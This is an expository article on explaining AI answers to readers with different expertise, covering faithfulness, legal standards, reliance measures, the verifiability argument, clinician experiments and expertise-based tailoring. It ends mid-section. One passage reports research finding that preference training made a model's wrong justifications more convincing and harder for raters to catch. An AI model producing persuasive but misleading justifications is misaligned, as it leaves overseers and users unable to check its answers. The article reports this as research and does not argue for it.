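# Explaining AI Reasoning to People with Different Expertise

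## What an explanation of an AI answer is, and how its value is measured

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that studies how to give people reasons for an AI system's output, such as a diagnosis, a credit score, a warning about a computer network or a paragraph of text. The reasons may be highlighted words, a written justification, a list of sources or a record of intermediate steps. Their readers differ greatly in what they already know, and experiments on whether such reasons improve decisions have given mixed results.

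Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant advises a customer who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure to take paracetamol for a sore back instead of ibuprofen. The customer needs to know, in ordinary words, what to take tonight and what would change the advice. The pharmacist who has to confirm the advice needs to know the drug interaction behind it (ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys), the dose and duration it assumes, and its source. The engineer who maintains the assistant may have no view on the medical advice, but needs to know whether the software looked up the right drug, which words in the question affected the answer, and whether any error could also occur with other drugs.

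*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) sorts the audiences that researchers have written about into developers, owners, regulators, domain experts and end users, and notes that an explanation that suits a developer may not suit a user or a domain expert. Much of the difference comes from domain expertise, which is knowledge of the answer's subject (here, medicines), and AI expertise, which is knowledge of how AI systems work. The pharmacist has domain expertise and perhaps no AI expertise, the engineer has the reverse, and the customer has neither. So the pharmacist can quickly spot a wrong dose and still mistake a fluent paragraph for a record of how the software reached its answer. The engineer would be less likely to make that mistake but could miss the wrong dose.

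### The main forms of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Interfaces usually show these scores as highlighting, so "lisinopril" might appear bright and "sore back" faint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to get the scores, including deleting or masking words and measuring how the output changes.

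A post-hoc explanation is a justification generated after the answer is fixed. (Researchers also call attribution scores "post hoc" because they compute them after the model has run.) A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text can influence the answer.

Evidence attribution links statements in an answer to the source passages that are supposed to support them. In the fact-checking interface from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, readers see the AI's verdict and an explanation, and can click on "Evidence 1" or "Evidence 2" to open them. A provenance chain goes further back, recording the steps from a claim through documents, tools and other claims to its origin. The pharmacist could use one to trace "avoid ibuprofen" to a leaflet, and then to the guideline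 behind it.

Highlights and reasoning traces mainly provide evidence about the model, while source links and provenance chains mainly provide evidence about the claim. So a passage that settles the question is useful to a pharmacist even if the model never used it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, and plausible if it looks sensible to its reader. It can have either quality without the other. A tidy medical rationale for "avoid ibuprofen" may have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer, while an exact account of the model's arithmetic may make no sense to either the pharmacist or the patient. Sun adds a third quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps users do what they set out to do.

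Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but its faithfulness is much harder to judge because nobody can directly observe the reasoning process it is supposed to match. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. For highlights, they remove the highlighted words and check whether the model becomes less confident in its answer, then keep only those words and check whether the answer stays the same. For written explanations, they insert a word that changes the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. These tests don't all measure the same thing. When Sun and co-workers trained models to do better on one faithfulness test for reasoning traces, the gains did not reliably carry over to other tests. A trace can be coherent and still be a rationalisation, even if the model wrote it before the answer.

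### Where the demand for fitted explanations comes from

Some of the pressure to fit explanations to their readers comes from public bodies. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes that an explainable system should supply reasons, that these should be meaningful and accurate, and that the system should operate only within the conditions for which its makers designed it. A system meets the "meaningful" principle if the intended recipient understands its explanations, so the standard depends on who the recipient is. The paper gives the example of a neuroscience professor who describes one finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and a parent.

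NIST uses the term "explanation accuracy" for roughly what others call faithfulness, which is separate from whether the decision itself is right. Phillips and colleagues accept that explanation accuracy can conflict with meaningfulness, because a detailed account may be accurate but useless to a lay reader, while a short one leaves out much of the process. The principles are non-binding proposals.

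The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding European law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. A dispute in Austria over a €10-a-month phone contract raised the question of what that phrase requires. A mobile operator had turned a customer away because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

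In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit a company had assessed automatically could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision".

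"Actually applied" requires an explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" means the same as NIST's "meaningful". Neither NIST nor the Court sets a test of whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. The Court comes closer, since it is hard to contest a decision without some idea of where it went wrong. But its ruling covers only decisions about a person made solely by automated means, so it doesn't apply to a pharmacist weighing an assistant's advice.

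### Measuring the effect on the reader

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure. Researchers ask readers whether the explanation was clear or helpful. Stated trust is nearly as easy to measure, also by questionnaire. Agreement measures behaviour, as the share of cases in which the reader goes along with the AI. None of these measures depends on whether the AI was right. To take that into account, researchers count overreliance (accepting a wrong AI answer) and underreliance (rejecting a right one). Accuracy of judgement combines the two, as the share of all answers that the reader correctly accepts or rejects.

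Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that trust cannot replace the behavioural measures. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway. Readers' confidence is no better a guide. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in three stages. The students got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) and rose only with the explanation, to 3.81. The sample was small, but judged by confidence alone, the explanations would have counted as a success even though accuracy did not improve.

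Agreement misleads in a less obvious way. In an invented example, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user judges every answer, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75 | 78 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 15 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 5 | 2 |
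| Agreement with the AI | 90 | 96 |
| Accuracy of judgement | 80 | 80 |

Agreement rises from 90 to 96, and a product team could report that explanations increased adoption. Accuracy of judgement stays at 80, because the user accepts three more right answers but also three more wrong ones. Whether the explanations helped depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer leads to a damaged kidney and rejecting a right one leads to a phone call to the pharmacist, the explanations did harm.

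A user who accepted all 100 answers unread would also score 80, so even accuracy of judgement can be high when a user has stopped checking. One remedy is to score right and wrong answers separately and average the two rates. Accepting everything then scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Without explanations, the user judges 94% of the right answers correctly and 25% of the wrong ones, an average of 59%. With explanations, the rates are 97.5% and 10%, and the average falls to 54%.

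*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) refines this measure. It also divides the answers by whether a rater judged them correctly before seeing any justification, and gives the four resulting groups equal weight so that easy cases don't dominate the score. Three language models did most of the rating, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 undergraduates (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). More accurate models tended to be harder to check. Training one small model to write what people prefer made its errors on school arithmetic harder to spot. Among wrong answers that raters had accepted without a justification, the share they caught with one fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made bad justifications more fluent. The undergraduates judged 83.6% of competition maths answers correctly from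 the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld object that overreliance and underreliance are both judged by outcomes nobody knew at the time. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether people defer when the AI is more likely to be right than they are, which they call strategy-graded reliance. By that standard, the user who accepts all 100 answers may be behaving reasonably if they can't check the answers and their own guesses would be worse. That seems right about the user, but an explanation that leaves them unable to check has still failed, because its purpose was to make checking possible.

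Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices as participants. An intervention improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six.

### Fok and Weld's verifiability argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for this variation. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer, and that it must make verification easy. The paper's standard of success is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate or efficient than either would be alone.

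Their model case is a maze, where the AI says whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", the reader can solve the maze or trust the AI, and neither lets the two perform better together than either would alone. If the AI also draws the path, the reader can accept the answer when the path crosses no wall and solve the maze by hand when it does. This can help even if the AI is less accurate than the reader on average. The check can confirm a "yes" but can't refute it, because a bad path doesn't show that no good path exists.

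In most tasks, people can't verify an AI's answer from its explanation alone. Fok and Weld compare two answers that are each explained by a highlighted passage. When asked where Albert Einstein was born, the AI answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, so the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. When asked whether a film review is positive, the AI answers yes and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Even if the highlight accurately shows what led the model to its answer, the reader still has to read the whole review to check it.

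An explanation can help by exposing an obviously bad reason, as when a cancer classifier's explanation highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom improves a decision, because models often go wrong for reasons that look credible. When a model is right for a bad reason, the reader may reject a correct answer or, at best, has to work out the answer alone.

For a single decision, then, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. A justification invented after the fact is good enough if the reader can use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld limit this claim to individual decisions and say that faithful explanations may be just what an engineer needs for debugging.

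Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not enable verification, and the human-AI team did not outperform its better member working alone. In five, the explanation enabled verification and the team did outperform its better member. In the remaining three, the team outperformed its better member without verification, but it did equally well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This perfect fit calls for some caution because Fok and Weld decided which explanations "enable verification" when the results were already known, and a theory that can classify each case afterwards is hard to refute.

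The theory could still be tested by measuring the effort of checking an answer separately, for example by timing readers, before looking at team performance. It would count against the theory if explanations repeatedly produced complementary performance without reducing that effort, or if they clearly reduced the effort without improving accuracy or speed. Fok and Weld make their own prediction about a maze with three exits, where the reader must decide which exit is nearest. Drawing the shortest path to the AI's chosen exit should not help, because the reader would still have to work out the other two paths, but drawing the shortest path to all three should. If the single path worked as well, that would also count against the theory.

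Two experiments from 2026 come close to such a test. Besides the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right on six in ten. Students who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, although they still missed over half of its errors. A reader can follow a verbal logic argument step by step, so the result fits the theory. But Fok and Weld had classed written rationales for logical reasoning as explanations that do not enable verification, and students in Cohen's experiment who saw expert-written rationales, taken from that earlier study, scored only 55.5%. Perhaps the language model's rationales made flaws easier to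 see, but this is a guess, because the experiment did not measure the effort of checking. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that students did better with the AI than they would have alone.

The 2026 study *To Believe or Not To Believe* found that retrieved passages and explanations written by a language model both let people judge AI answers faster with no loss of overall accuracy. However, people were worse at detecting the AI's errors when they had the written explanations. Time saved is therefore a poor measure of how much easier checking became, since people also save time by not checking. A fair test of the theory would have to measure both speed and errors caught.

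The effort needed to check an answer also depends on the reader. Fok and Weld say that readers can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a good solution. Anyone can see whether a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but to use a highlighted dark patch on a prostate scan, a reader has to know where the prostate is and that a dark area can mean a tumour.

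## The same explanation shown to people with different knowledge

Researchers have shown the same explanation to people with different knowledge to find out how much that knowledge matters. Studies of AI expertise have compared AI students with people who know nothing about AI, and studies of domain expertise have mostly compared doctors with one another.

### AI expertise and unlabelled numbers

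*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), a study of explainable AI (XAI), asked people to imagine that they were space explorers stuck on another planet, relying on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Participants watched videos of three robots. All three ran the same software, so they made the same moves, and only the text on the screen differed. One robot displayed a reason for each move in ordinary English, another just stated the move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed only a row of numbers.

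The numbers were Q-values. In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error to estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. That estimate is the action's Q-value, and the program takes the action with the highest one. The numbers therefore determined the robot's moves, but they show only that one action scored higher than another, not why. Participants could not tell even that much, because nobody told them what the numbers were or which number belonged to which action. The English reasons came from a translation model that produces what a person might have said while making the same move. They were designed to be plausible and did not report the program's calculations.

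The AI group was 96 undergraduates at a US university who had already sat exams on this kind of learning. The comparison group was 83 US crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education. Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. They also explained each ranking in writing.

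Both groups ranked the robot with English reasons first overall but disagreed about the other two. The crowdworkers had about twice the students' odds of ranking the plain-statement robot higher, and about half their odds of ranking the numbers robot higher. The students found the plain statements easier to understand than the numbers, yet judged the numbers robot more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign that the robot used an algorithm, although all three robots ran on the same one. They also expected the numbers to be useful for debugging, even when they couldn't understand them. A few correctly guessed what the numbers meant.

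The crowdworkers preferred the plain statements to the numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. They liked being able to see that the robot's words matched its moves. Some took their own confusion as evidence that the robot was intelligent. One who couldn't understand the output wrote, "I deemed it to be intelligent".

Ehsan and colleagues call this an unwarranted faith in numbers and conclude that the AI students were more prone to it. This suggests that technical readers won't necessarily see through raw model output. But the study measured only impressions. Participants didn't have to predict a robot's next move or catch a mistake, so the results can't show which group would have done so more often. Students in an AI course also aren't practising engineers, and they probably differ from crowdworkers in more than their knowledge of AI.

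### Doctors given right and wrong advice

Experiments with doctors do measure decisions. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in doing so. Each doctor reviewed eight cases, and the analysis covered six of them. Every case came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, and half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. Some doctors read that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but a senior radiologist had prepared all of it.

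The arrows raised the non-specialists' accuracy by 5.66 percentage points and the radiologists' by 3.41, and only the non-specialists' gain was statistically significant. Non-specialists who saw the arrows and the AI label reached 86.8% accuracy, close to the 88.0% reached by radiologists who saw no arrows and believed that a colleague had written the advice.

This is weaker evidence for giving explanations to less expert readers than it appears. The difference between the two gains is small, and the statistical model did not include a test of whether the arrows helped one group more than the other. The radiologists also had less room to improve. More seriously, all the advice was correct, so a doctor who simply agreed with it counted as accurate. The result would have been the same whether the arrows helped doctors check the diagnosis or just made them more likely to agree with it. In an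 earlier experiment with the same cases, some of the advice was wrong and doctors often failed to reject it. Gaube and colleagues expected that the doctors in the new experiment would also have failed to reject wrong advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did include wrong advice. They asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to decide whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the study used nine written cases, and 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations while 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from a standard model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were images meant to show the basis for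 each prediction.

Standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not make up for this loss. The clinicians routinely treat the illnesses in the study, so general medical training is evidently not enough for image-based explanations to protect them from bad advice. However, the experiment did not compare clinicians with different levels of expertise.

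Both studies date from a time when medical AI mostly meant image classifiers, with arrows or highlighted regions as explanations. Such explanations seem to add little even for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. On their own they got 82.5% right, compared with 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was too small to distinguish from chance.

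### When a person and an AI together beat both

The neurosurgeons did better with AI than without it, but complementary performance also requires the pair to beat the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that allowed both comparisons and were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

They used Hedges' *g* to put results from diagnoses, hotel reviews and other tasks on one scale. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

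In October 2026 the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger analysis covering only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The two analyses share almost no studies but agree on the main result.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
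|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

People do better with AI than without it, but on average the pair does worse than whichever of the two is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the pair did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

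One experiment included two tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. On bird photographs, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI again got 73%, and the two together got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

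A rough calculation shows how large that difference in judgement would have to be. It assumes that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and that the person always chooses one of their two answers. The pair's accuracy is then the share of cases where both are right, plus the share where only one is right multiplied by how often the person chooses correctly in those cases. For the birds, both are right in 59% of cases (0.81 × 0.73) and only one is right in 36%, so to reach 90% accuracy, people must have chosen correctly in about 86% of the cases where only one was right. For the hotel reviews, both are right in 40% and only one in 48%, so 69% accuracy means choosing correctly about 60% of the time. Always siding with the AI would have been correct in 69% of those reviews, so people's own judgement about when to overrule it made the result worse.

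Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers should give them less attention. The type of participant made no significant difference either, but it did matter whether the person was better than the AI at the task. Participant type doesn't settle this, since a qualified doctor can be worse than the AI and an amateur who knows birds can be better.

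In the newer analysis, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone than studies without explanations (*p* = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because the two groups of studies may differ in many other ways and because they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. If the AI is usually better than the person, explanations could also raise people's scores merely by persuading them to agree with it. Comparing the person and AI together with the better of the two alone would separate persuasion from checking, and the paper reports no benefit from explanations on that comparison. It does report a benefit from dividing the work so that the person and the AI handle different parts of the task.

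### Whether experience protects against wrong advice

If skilled people know better when to overrule an AI, experienced doctors should follow its wrong advice less often than beginners do. The clearest evidence comes from a breast imaging experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

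| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got most of the cases wrong.

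*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper divide in an experiment. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast cases, which GPT-4 Turbo had drafted and two radiologists had checked. Each case was a written report with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a statement interpreting that estimate. Every case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a deliberately wrong one, and each resident saw only one version of each case. The residents then recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

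Ten residents in their first three years of training chose the right course in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For the cancers, where a mistake matters most, their score fell from 92% to 48%. The other ten, who were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging, scored 90.7% with sound estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. The advanced residents also had less confidence in the wrong estimates, with a median rating of 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 among the junior residents.

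Surprisingly, trainees stayed at about 90%, while very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study fell to 45.5%. Some of this difference could be luck, since each group had ten people. But the advice was also easier for the residents to check. They read written descriptions of the findings, so anyone who had learned the grading rules could compare the description with the estimate. The wrong estimates were also 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sound ones. The radiologists had to find and judge the features in the image themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check, which fits this account and Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability.

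These breast-imaging experiments tested a suggested grade and a risk estimate, with little or no explanation. Two other experiments from 2026 gave doctors fuller explanations from language models.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without a language model. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without the model. Those who saw the other two formats scored 5.0 and 2.5 points higher, differences that could be due to chance.

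Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated it 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw little or no explanation. The reasoning seemed to protect against errors only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, where radiologists repeated a wrong top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis). When the researchers kept only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

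Experience made little difference to this pattern. Radiologists with under 12 years' experience and those with more both tended to be most accurate with the step-by-step reasoning. General radiologists and subspecialists working on cases in their own field also did better with it than with the list of five. But these comparisons measured overall accuracy, not how often each group rejected bad advice.

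*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether physicians reject bad advice. The participants were 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience since finishing their specialist training. They answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with gains at every level of experience.

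In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no passage supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. No passage could really have supported a wrong answer, and Chanda and colleagues think the doctors mistook passages on the right disease or drug for passages that settled the question. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages looked convincing, so doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support for another. Even so, these specialists had the source text and instructions to check it, and the check often misled them.

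Experts are therefore better protected from wrong AI advice than novices, but only partly and only in some tasks. The evidence is good for grading mammograms, where experience reduced the damage but left much of it. It is promising but thin for choosing what to do about a written breast-imaging report, where advanced training almost removed the damage. Experienced doctors benefit from the AI on dermatology questions with cited passages and radiology cases with written reasoning, but neither experiment shows that they resist its errors better than their juniors do. Settling the question would take a study that shows experts and novices the same reasons for the same wrong answers, with enough participants to tell the groups apart, and that study is still missing. Ehsan and colleagues give no reason to expect that AI expertise protects people from wrong advice.

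Experts who outperform novices can still do worse than the AI. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4, now several generations old, outscored every group of radiologists when it worked alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without one, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians using such models and found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat the AI alone. On tasks like these, specialists, like the people judging hotel reviews, have to recognise the minority of cases in which the more accurate AI is wrong.

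## Rewriting an answer for the reader's level

If readers with different knowledge get different things from the same explanation, an obvious remedy is to write a different one for each reader. The answer should stay the same, while the vocabulary, amount of detail and assumed background change. The pharmacy customer and the pharmacist would both read that paracetamol is the safer choice with lisinopril, but the pharmacist's version could discuss doses and use "antihypertensive" without defining it.

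### How a system tailors an answer

The system first needs an estimate of the reader's level. The user may provide one by typing "explain this to a beginner", or an employer's software may supply a job title. Otherwise, the system has to infer the level. The system then adds the level to the language model's instructions, along with a description of what such readers know and need, and the model writes the answer.

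*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a system that estimates a person's expertise separately for each question, since someone can know one topic well and the next hardly at all. It uses both the wording of the question and the way the person typed it. The interface records the time of each key press and release. For each word, the software calculates how long the person held the keys, how long they paused between them and how much both times varied. It also includes the typing speed and the number of backspaces. The idea is that someone who knows the term "multilevel queue scheduling" will type it quickly and steadily, while someone who has just met it will hesitate.

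GPT-4.1 receives the question, the typing summary and ten other questions from the same person, each labelled with the level the person reported. It estimates the person's usual level from those ten and normally adjusts it by at most one step for the new question. A request for a definition suggests a lower level, and a question about an edge case suggests a higher one. Hesitation over technical terms can lower the estimate, but fluent typing alone can't raise it. The result is one of five levels, from novice to expert.

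A second prompt describes that kind of reader to the model that writes the answer. It recommends simple, concrete explanations for a novice and calls for dense text with theoretical depth for an expert. The model works from the question and the reader's level, with no reference answer to compare against, so the novice's and expert's answers may differ in content as well as wording.

Park and colleagues tested the system with 40 students of chemistry, computer science and business. Each student researched a topic in each field, and together they asked 1,270 questions, rating their own expertise before each one. ExPerT's estimates were off by 0.398 of a level on average. The reported 65.7% cut in error is relative to In-Dialogue Learning, an earlier method that infers a user's traits from past conversations and was off by 1.162 levels.

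That comparison overstates ExPerT's advantage, because In-Dialogue Learning ran on LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, while ExPerT had GPT-4.1 and ten labelled examples from each person. Students also called themselves novices for 651 of the questions, so a program that always guessed "novice" would have been off by only 0.95 of a level, which is less than In-Dialogue Learning's error. ExPerT was off by 0.488 when it used the text alone, and adding the typing data reduced that error by about 18%.

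The students preferred answers tailored to the level they had reported. For each question, they saw a tailored and an untailored answer side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated their satisfaction with each out of 5. The tailored answers averaged 4.36, compared with 3.71 for the untailored ones. In a follow-up, 16 of the students also rated answers tailored to their inferred level. These scored 3.98, almost the same as answers based on the reported level (4.01) and higher than untailored ones (3.59).

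The students all read both kinds of answer before taking a multiple-choice quiz, so their scores can't show whether tailoring helped them understand more.

### One question at three levels

The answers below, written as an illustration, show what can drop out as the text gets simpler.

| Reader | Why is the sky blue? | What this version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate | Air molecules are much smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so they scatter it in inverse proportion to the fourth power of wavelength. Blue light (450 nm) scatters about four times as strongly as red (650 nm). Violet scatters even more, but sunlight contains less of it and our eyes are less sensitive to it. When the sun is on the horizon, absorption by ozone causes most of the blue overhead. | The derivation of the law; the effect of dust and haze |
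| High school | Sunlight is a mixture of colours. Air molecules scatter short wavelengths, such as blue, more than long ones, such as red, so blue light reaches us from all over the sky. | How much more; why the sky isn't violet; the role of ozone |
| Elementary school | Sunlight has many colours in it. Air bounces blue light around more than any other colour, so the sky looks blue. | Wavelengths and molecules, as well as everything missing from the high-school version |

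The elementary version also contains a mistake, because air scatters violet more than blue. Saying that air scatters blue "more than red" would have been correct and just as easy to read. Simplifying the answer therefore didn't require the error, but only someone who knows about violet can catch it, and the intended reader doesn't know.

With that correction, the reader can check even the simplest version. If air scatters blue light more than red, sunlight should lose much of its blue when it passes through a lot of air, as it does at sunset, and the setting sun does look red.

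### The case for tailoring

The best argument for tailoring comes from educational psychology. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, Kalyuga explains the expertise reversal effect, in which teaching methods that reduce the load on beginners' working memory can stop helping more knowledgeable learners and may even hold them back. Beginners need the extra detail to understand the subject, while knowledgeable readers already understand it and, according to *Rethinking pre-training*, have to spend effort processing detail that adds nothing to their understanding.

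The effect occurs with written explanations too. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes a series of studies in which readers who knew little about a subject understood a more elaborate text better, while those who knew enough understood a sparser one better. In another study, adding a long verbal explanation to an equation did not help advanced students, who could already read the equation. A 2025 meta-analysis of this research by Tetzlaff and colleagues covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*.

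These studies are about learning from teaching materials, which is fairly different from judging an AI's answer. But they predict that a wrong guess about the reader's expertise will do harm, whether it gives an expert too many basics or leaves a novice without them.

There is also direct evidence that AI rewriting can help novices. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both. They excluded anyone with a background in the texts' subjects. Readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. On biomedical papers, the gain was 14.6 percentage points.

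Confidence sometimes rose when accuracy did not, as with Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles. For the biology and literature texts, for example, Guidroz and colleagues report a significant rise in confidence but no clear gain in comprehension. The experiment excluded experts, so it couldn't show whether simplification slows them down, as the expertise reversal effect would predict.

### Whether the text suits the intended reader

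Asking a model to write for a high-school reader doesn't ensure that it will. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) assembled 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, which GPT-4 had drafted and people had filtered. They then had language models answer each one for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education.

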